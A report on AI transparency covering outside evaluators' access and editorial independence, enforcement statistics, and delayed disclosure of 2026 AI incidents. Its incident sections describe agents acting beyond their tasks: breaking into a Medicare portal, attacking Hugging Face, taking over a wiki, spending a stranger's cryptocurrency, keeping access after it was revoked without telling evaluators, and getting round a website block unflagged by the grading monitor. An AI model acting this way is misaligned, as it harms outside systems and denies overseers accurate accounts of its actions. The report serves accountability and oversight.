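Some conflicts of interest are easier to avoid. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. According to NPR, neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose all financial relationships and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. It also recommends standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most favourable auditor.

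Finally, a conclusion needs a date and a statement of what would invalidate it. If an auditor approves a set of safeguards that includes a filter, and the company replaces the filter a month later, the approval no longer applies to the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings should lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

### Access levels and assurance levels

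Two proposals from January 2026 would let a developer describe an outside evaluation in standard terms. One defines "access levels" for the access evaluators received, and the other defines "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities. The levels combine access to the model with information about it, such as its training data, the company's own test results and its safeguards.

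| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | They also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words ("grey-box") | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
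| AL3 | They can examine all the internal workings and train the model further ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Their scheme has a separate scale for time, which runs from no access before release to more than 20 business days. For example, Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to explain the EU code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in practical terms. They match AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. A developer could therefore describe the lowest level of access as best practice, so disclosing the level is more informative than using the phrase.

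Developers have reasons to resist the higher levels. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of what each visitor opened.

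The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* measure how far an auditor has to take the company's word:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.
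- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, but is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Evaluators could have full AL3 access to a model and still provide only AAL-1 assurance if they had to rely on the company's account of which safeguards customers get. A developer should therefore state both the access level and the assurance level.

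AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for evaluations. Evaluators must have enough technical access to do the assessment, and they must answer a list of questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio only five days. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall because it follows AEF-1, so the standard can expose poor terms even when it can't prevent them. METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, were also early adopters, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

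Another proposal, Audit Cards, would standardise how evaluators report their work, including the level and type of access they had. These schemes overlap, so a developer doesn't need to adopt them all. The simplest option is to complete the AEF-1 questions and add the access and assurance levels.

### How much access is enough?

More access should make an evaluation better, but companies resist giving it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with other resources.

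In one study, researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access each had to the model's internals, how many queries it could make, and the size of its network, which stood in for computing power. They then looked for combinations that gave equally good results. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with full access and few queries, a company could offer either combination.

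The answer depended on the task:

- The first task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people. The number of queries and computing power mattered more than access. The auditors worked on 1,650 small models made for the purpose.
- The second was to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different question. Access to the model's internal workings was decisive.
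- The third was to detect lies by four large language models. The first layer of internal access helped a lot, and more queries and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lie that the auditor had not seen before, more access did not always help, but more computing power did.

The first result makes sense because the precision of a measured gap between groups depends largely on sample size, and access to the model's internals is a poor substitute for more queries. With 100 queries split evenly between two groups, the margin of error for a difference in yes-or-no decisions can be as large as ±20 percentage points, but with 10,000 queries it falls to about ±2.

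Access was most valuable in the second task, where the developer might be cheating. An auditor who can see only a model's answers is unlikely to notice that someone has changed them, which weakens the case for trusting companies that offer only limited access. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send prompts did not.

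Two of the three tasks in the experiments used small models trained for the study, and none measured a dangerous capability such as help with weapons. A better-designed auditor might also do more with the same resources. The results still show that a developer should report how many queries and how much computing power the evaluators had. A company that refuses access to a model's internal workings could at least give evaluators plenty of both, although that would not be enough to detect manipulation.

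### How many companies name their evaluators

The 2025 FMTI had two questions on outside evaluation: whether the developer discloses which outside bodies evaluated the model before deployment, and whether it discloses whom it contracted to evaluate risks. Wan and colleagues list limited outside involvement among the main weaknesses of companies' evaluations. They found that only some companies let outsiders assess their models before release.

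Both questions are about names, the easiest of the ten items to disclose. In its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as evaluators, and added that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. That is more than many developers disclose, but a reader cannot learn from this answer alone how long each group had, who paid, or whether OpenAI could stop publication.

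### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Control over publication became a public dispute in 2026. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Readers of the note know that OpenAI could have changed something important, though the note doesn't show that it did.

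The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, had similar constraints. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, though OpenAI had originally planned for two. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. There was so much material that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

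OpenAI redacted non-public information from the published report, and METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The researchers said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

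Developers should be able to correct factual errors in a report about them, but not change its emphasis or tone, which determine what a busy reader takes away. A developer that objects to the emphasis can publish a reply, so that readers see both views. If evaluators soften the report instead, readers can't tell what changed.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei said AI companies should have embedded evaluators who can publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

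More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on 18 September with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October. They listed five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, control their own text and disclose conflicts. They have no other significant business with the company, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
- Companies use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
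- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact only to protect a few interests such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues regardless.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition because it does other work for Anthropic. Several signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from these terms. That is a reason to look closely at the funding conditions, but the conditions on publication and access mostly help readers.

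On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four safety measures is working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary and has no rules on how to conduct the reviews, so a company could keep this promise by hiring a friendly firm for a week and publishing nothing.

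In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two people familiar with the discussions, said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

The companies worried about trade secrets, especially that evaluators might take information to a rival. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The concern is real, but another source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also show how risky a model is.

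Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said familiar evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. That is better than the arrangement METR had described in June, when OpenAI did require approval.

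### What the companies have agreed since

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a team of six evaluators from METR employee-like access, including company computers, desks and internal tools. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

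These terms come close to the open letter's, but only METR has them. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Those in the middle tier can publish without permission but have less access than METR. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing. A system card that cites an outside evaluator should therefore state the evaluator's tier.

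Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect, which partly concedes this weakness.

METR's two reports of 5 November came from separate work that had begun before the pledges, under broader redaction rights. METR could publish its main conclusions and disagree with Anthropic about the warning threshold, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

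This is a stronger argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, though it also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. A second evaluator or a government body could test it if allowed to see the redacted evidence and publish whether it supports the conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. The table draws on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

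| Group | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to, and may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success | One training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
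| Transluce | Spend six weeks judging OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to help monitor and correct their training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms are unusually clear about publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo will also test specific claims, such as that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers. This follows the approach in Apollo Research's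 *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and makes the results easier to use, because readers can see which claims passed the tests.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, and the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. He also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, these are useful evaluations of models, training and tests, but not an audit of the company.

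Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. They had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had apparently dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may make other employees more cautious. If he is right, evaluators may learn less from interviews than their formal access suggests.

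OpenAI says the agreements are a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible because the accord requires so little. OpenAI also calls them a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027. When it reports the results, it should publish the terms of each engagement next to the findings, because readers who see "four independent assessors" would expect much more uniform scrutiny than these agreements provide.

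### Safe harbour for uninvited researchers

All these evaluators work by agreement with the company. Other researchers test AI products without asking, and they often find problems that the company did not think to look for. But trying to bypass a model's safeguards can break the terms of use, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be sued or lose the account needed for the work.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. To be useful, it should cover safety problems, such as a model that gives dangerous advice, as well as conventional security flaws, such as a leak of user data. It should also protect researchers from account bans and state what they must do in return, such as reporting a serious flaw privately before publishing it. A bug bounty is not a substitute, because it pays for certain kinds of flaw and may not protect a researcher who finds another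 kind.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments and developers create safe harbours for researchers who follow established good practice. This condition is meant to prevent people who steal data or damage systems from escaping liability by calling their actions research.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 do not cover uninvited researchers, and Governor Newsom's proposal to widen them would not change that. For now, these researchers depend largely on each company's promises. The FMTI scores developers on whether they disclose their policy on legal action against outside evaluators who do good-faith research. Researchers should read the company's answer in Stanford CRFM's reports as well as its score, because a published policy may protect them less than they need.

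## Disclosing usage rules, enforcement and incidents

Developers disclose their rules for using a model much more readily than what happens when someone breaks them. In the 2025 FMTI, every company stated which uses it permits and prohibits, but companies averaged only 43% of the points for monitoring after release, or about three out of seven. Wan and colleagues' seven questions on monitoring cover bug bounties, a process for reporting flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, security incidents, misuse incidents, work with governments after release, and user feedback.

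### Rules for people and rules for the model

An acceptable use policy should state who may use the model and which uses the developer allows, allows only on certain conditions, or forbids. Wan and colleagues ask about the rules on a model's five largest distribution channels and about differences between regions. A customer who reaches a model through a cloud provider may face different rules from someone who uses the developer's own app.

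A developer also needs rules for the model's own behaviour. The use policy might forbid users from writing malware, but the developer still has to decide whether the model should explain how a famous computer virus worked. Some developers publish these rules in a document called a model spec. A useful spec states the model's default behaviour, the exceptions, and the parts a business customer may change.

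The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with publishing its model specs and system prompts. The FMTI gives a point for publishing the default prompt of a single distribution channel, which is a lenient standard. A developer can change a system prompt overnight without retraining the model, and a business that builds on the model can usually write its own. A system card should therefore state which prompt the testers used, and the developer should keep old prompts online with their dates. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a change in behaviour came from new training or new instructions.

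Publishing a rule gives attackers little help, but exact details of how the company detects violations could help people avoid detection. A developer can still describe its enforcement in general terms, including whether it relies on software, staff or user reports, and which penalties it applies.

### What an enforcement table can show

Enforcement figures are more informative when they show what happened to accounts at each stage, from the first warning sign to the last appeal. The table below uses invented numbers covering a six-month period and assumes staff review every account before suspending it.

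| Step | Accounts | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 50,000,000 | |
| Flagged by software or other users | 60,000 | 0.12% |
| Reviewed by staff | 40,000 | 67% |
| Suspended | 20,000 | 50% |
| Appealed | 2,000 | 10% |
| Reinstated | 400 | 20% |

The table shows that staff never reviewed a third of the flagged accounts. They suspended half of the accounts they did review, and one in five appeals succeeded. The other reviewed accounts may have been false alarms or minor violations that led only to a warning, so a fuller table would count warnings separately.

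The table can't show how many accounts the company suspended by mistake. The 400 reinstated accounts are 2% of all suspensions, but some people who did nothing wrong won't have appealed. If the company was wrong about the other 18,000 accounts as often as it was about those whose owners appealed, it suspended 4,000 accounts by mistake, or 20% of the total. The real figure is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The estimate also depends on whether the company judges appeals fairly.

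A reader also can't tell how much misuse the company missed. The company could estimate this by checking a random sample of accounts it had not suspended. Suppose it has suspended 20,000 accounts for breaking the rules, and it finds 5 more violators in a sample of 10,000 from the remaining 50 million. That suggests about 25,000 violators are still active, so the company caught 20,000 out of 45,000, or 44%. Because the sample contains only five cases, the number still active could be anywhere from about 8,000 to 58,000, which would put the share caught between 26% and 71%. Even this range is more useful than a count of suspensions alone, although the company would need strict privacy rules for reading the accounts of people it doesn't suspect.

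A rise in suspensions could come from more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter rules. Figures for each type of violation would help, since 20,000 suspensions for spam would be much less serious than 20,000 for attempts to build weapons.

The FMTI covers whether a company discloses how it enforces its use policy and whether it publishes statistics. In 2025 Wan and colleagues dropped older questions about whether companies justify their decisions and hear appeals. This is a loss, because appeals are often the only public evidence of mistakes.

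### Anthropic's published figures

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months. The figures for early 2026 come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and those for late 2024 come from its *Platform Security* (2025). The appeals figures for late 2025 come from the campaign site No AI Lockout, which copied them from Anthropic's page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
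|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the last period as in the one before. People appealed at about the same rate, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to correct them. Some of the overturned bans could also date from an earlier period. Anthropic doesn't explain the change on the page, although a sentence or two would have been enough.

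The number of bans is not a measure of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company may ban an account created from an unsupported location. If both are banned, a student in a country Anthropic doesn't serve and a criminal who uses Claude to write malware each add one to the total.

The definition of a ban may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) listed only Usage Policy violations as grounds for action, and reported 690,000 bans for the first half of that year. The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) added violations of the terms of service and the supported regions policy, and reported 1.45 million bans. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic started counting more kinds of ban, which would explain part of the increase, or only described the same practice more fully.

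Unlike the invented table, Anthropic's figures don't include the numbers of active, flagged and reviewed accounts. Anthropic says it may also warn or suspend users, but its figures don't cover either penalty. Readers can calculate how often appeals succeed, but they can't tell how accurate the flags are or which rules people break.

Anthropic's child safety figures are more detailed. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files to known abuse material, 2,018 came from software that looks for new material, and 193 concerned other offences, such as grooming. These add up to 14,825, leaving a small gap of 254 reports that a footnote could have explained.

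The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some of this reporting. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers content moderation, enforcement and complaints, though only for certain features of Claude.ai.

### One model with several levels of access

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions.

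These access tiers are useful because a security firm may need working exploits to test its clients' defences, and a model that refuses everyone would be useless to it. But tiers make a system card easy to misread. If a card reports that a model refuses 99% of requests for exploits, that could be true of the general version and false of the version for security firms, which exists to help with such requests. Developers should state which version each claim in the card covers.

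For each tier, the developer should also publish:

- who can get access, and how it checks them
- which safeguards it has removed or loosened
- which use policy applies, and how the company monitors use
- roughly how many organisations and people have access
- what happens if an approved user shares the account or loses control of it

The number of users matters because the risk of a stolen or shared account grows with it. A version that 50 firms can use is much easier to monitor than one with 50,000 approved accounts, even if the developer calls both "restricted". The FMTI gives a company a point for disclosing that it provides specialised access to a model, even if the company doesn't explain how the safeguards differ.

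Companies also run versions of their models internally that they do not sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The agent that broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026 was one of these internal versions. No one could have foreseen the break-in from figures on how well the public version resists misuse.

### Bug bounties and misuse reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws. The FMTI gives a point for a public bounty that covers the model itself. In 2025, this was one of only two questions on which OpenAI earned a point and Anthropic didn't. The FMTI team had compiled Anthropic's answers itself, so it may have overlooked something. By February 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap referred to a public bounty.

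The scope of a bounty determines what people will look for. If a company pays only for flaws that leak customer data, few people will spend weeks checking whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. A developer should publish the scope, the payments and how quickly it replies, then report each year how many flaws people submitted, how many it confirmed and how many it fixed. It also needs a way for people to report flaws outside the bounty's scope.

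Misuse reports describe how people have used a model to do harm and how the company stopped them. The Future of Life Institute praises OpenAI for publishing these regularly, and Anthropic publishes similar reports. The reports help other companies recognise the same methods. But the company chooses the cases, so readers can't use them to judge how common misuse is or how much goes undetected. Each case would be more informative if the company stated which rule the person broke, how long the activity lasted before the company noticed, and whether staff, software or an outsider noticed it first.

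### How long incidents stayed secret

In some incidents, the model does something nobody asked for, even though nobody misused it. Several became public in 2026, often long after they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploads a file to the internet so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | About 11 months |
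| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring 2026 | Early September | Reuters | Several months |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare portal | 19 June | 24 September | The Australian government | 97 days |
| An OpenAI model spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | Mid-October | OpenAI | About 16 weeks |
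| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days from the start |

The Indian Express reported the file upload in *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and NDTV reported the wiki episode in *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July. Financiarul reported the wallet case in *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026).

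In half of these cases, an outsider made the incident public before the developer did. In the other half, the developer disclosed it first, but only after at least three months. Six well-known cases aren't enough to establish a typical delay, and the table leaves out any incidents that remain secret. Besides OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express.

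Part of the delay comes from slow detection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the four incidents OpenAI published in October all dated from June, and that OpenAI found three of them only in August or September. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose even the two it rated critical. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI took a week to notice that its agent had hacked a company. A long delay can mean that a company monitored its models badly, kept quiet about what it knew, or both. Readers can tell which only if the notice gives the date of discovery.

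### The Medicare timeline

The Medicare breach has the most detailed public record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the events in Australian time. (It was still 18 June in California when the agent broke in.)

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal | 0 |
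| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

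OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, during a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. The slow search is understandable given the amount of material, but the wait afterwards is harder to defend because the portal stayed online with a flaw that OpenAI knew how to exploit and someone else could have found.

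The Australian government was also responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Officials then took another eight days to inform the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for its slow notification, but also said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

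The documents also show why a developer may have to delay a public statement. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both agreed. Publishing details while the portal was still vulnerable could have helped attackers. But this risk is a reason to tell the affected organisation sooner, so that it can fix the flaw and the public can learn about the incident.

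### What the notices left out

An accurate incident notice can still mislead readers. OpenAI's email to Services Australia said that its review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords. This is strong evidence that no patient was affected if OpenAI checked a complete log of the agent's actions, but much weaker evidence if some logs were missing. The passages of the email that Information Age quotes don't describe the logs or explain the 29-day wait.

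OpenAI's July statement on the Hugging Face attack gave an incomplete picture of its scale, at least as the press relayed it. Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* summarised reports that one autonomous agent had gone rogue during a test. In August, METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, though OpenAI may not have known this in July. The same behaviour in hundreds of agents is less likely to be a fluke than in one, and suggests a fault in how the company trained or tested them.

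On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites. It named two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data, and said it had found no use of the commission's login details or access to its non-public information. The same day, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education website (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found suspicious activity on other federal and state websites, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. A company that discloses an incident before finishing its investigation should state which systems and dates it has checked so far, so that readers don't mistake a partial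 list for a complete one.

Some of OpenAI's later reports are better. In October it published two critical incidents. In one, a model entered an organisation's internal system, kept its access after someone reversed its changes, downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not tell its evaluators. In the other, a model got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI admitted that the AI model grading the second task had not consistently flagged this behaviour, which is useful to disclose because it shows a weakness in the company's monitoring as well as in the agent.

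OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Readers can't calculate a rate from that number, even though the company has described searching billions of runs. When it published six reports in September, OpenAI warned that they were not a complete account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. If its monitoring catches one incident in five, 19 known incidents would imply about 95 in total. For readers to calculate a rate, OpenAI would have to publish how many runs it searched, how many incidents it found (including those it chose not to describe), and how often its search detects incidents that testers have planted.

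### Deadlines and criteria for disclosure

The September reports came with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company decides what to publish. Any employee can flag an incident. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

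- OpenAI aims to publish incidents that need little further investigation within six business days.
- It aims to publish those that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- It sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, which may involve notifying outsiders.

The framework is better than having no published process, but it sets no deadline for the most serious incidents. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for large investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Had the 12-day target existed in August and applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it told Services Australia. A complex investigation can take months, but a developer can usually confirm much sooner that an incident happened. It could publish a short notice by a fixed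 date and add the findings later.

The criteria for disclosure matter as much as the deadline. OpenAI knew about the wiki takeover and chose not to disclose it, later explaining that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That resemblance is a poor reason not to disclose, because readers need to know when a problem happens again, especially if the company had said it was fixed. For a minor repeat, a dated one-line entry would be enough.

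Existing rules don't clearly cover such cases. OpenAI said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators. But a takeover of an abandoned wiki doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories of harm, and the public wouldn't see the report anyway. The FMTI has questions about security incidents and misuse, but none specifically about a model that misbehaves without causing a breach.

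OpenAI has said it will work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria. A simple rule would be to disclose any case in which a model acts on an outside system without permission, whether or not it causes measurable harm. The notice should contain:

- the dates on which the incident began and ended, the company discovered it, and it told those affected
- the model, its access tier and the safeguards that were on
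- the task the model had, and what it did instead
- which systems and data it reached, and which logs the company checked
- who or what detected it, and which monitoring failed to
- whether similar incidents have happened before, and how widely the company has searched for them
- what the company changed, and whether it has tested the change

The developer can leave out the affected organisation's name and the method until that organisation has fixed the vulnerability, but should still publish the dates.

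## Measuring the gaps in model cards across developers

Model cards can leave out whole subjects. To find out how common such gaps are, researchers check many cards against the same questions and count those left unanswered. The results depend heavily on how they count. *AI Transparency Atlas* gave xAI about 80% of the available points, which put it among the best-documented developers, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave it zero on all seven topics.

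Both scores may be correct. *AI Transparency Atlas* awards most of its points for subjects such as jailbreaks, cyber risk, training data and model design, and it searched the public web for answers. Reuel and colleagues scored effects on society, such as bias, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data, and they looked at what developers published when they released a model. (Anka Reuel also led the later work on Evaluation Cards.)

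### What the studies counted

Four other studies have counted gaps in different ways. In early 2024, *What's documented in AI?* examined which parts of a standard template developers had filled in. Puhlfürß and colleagues checked ten cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and earlier research. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* searched cards for safety-related words. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered agents, which are AI products that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks.

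| Study | Sample | Procedure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's documented in AI?* | 32,111 cards on Hugging Face | Completion of template sections | Cards varied widely in how informative they were |
| Puhlfürß and colleagues | 10 cards | People coded the text by theme | Five recommended cards met 13 of 43 requirements between them; five trending cards met 11 |
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 release reports | People scored seven topics from 0 to 3 | 50% to 92% of reports had nothing on a topic, depending on the topic |
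| *AI Transparency Atlas*, first part | 100 cards on Hugging Face | Presence and depth of each category | Over 90% covered model architecture; about 65% covered safety evaluation |
| *AI Transparency Atlas*, second part | 50 models | Three language models scored public documents | The best developers earned about 80%; most earned below 60% |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | People filled in 45 fields for each | No public information for 135 of 240 safety fields |
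| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* | The 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Keyword search | 288 cards contained a word linked to information security |

*AI Transparency Atlas* found safety evaluation in about 65% of the model cards, and bias and out-of-scope uses in about 60% each. Only interpretability, meaning explanations of how the model reaches its answers, was below half, at about 20%. These figures come from the paper's text and don't match a caption that puts safety-critical categories "often" below 50%. The stronger finding is that many cards that mentioned safety or bias had only a superficial statement.

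### Choosing the models

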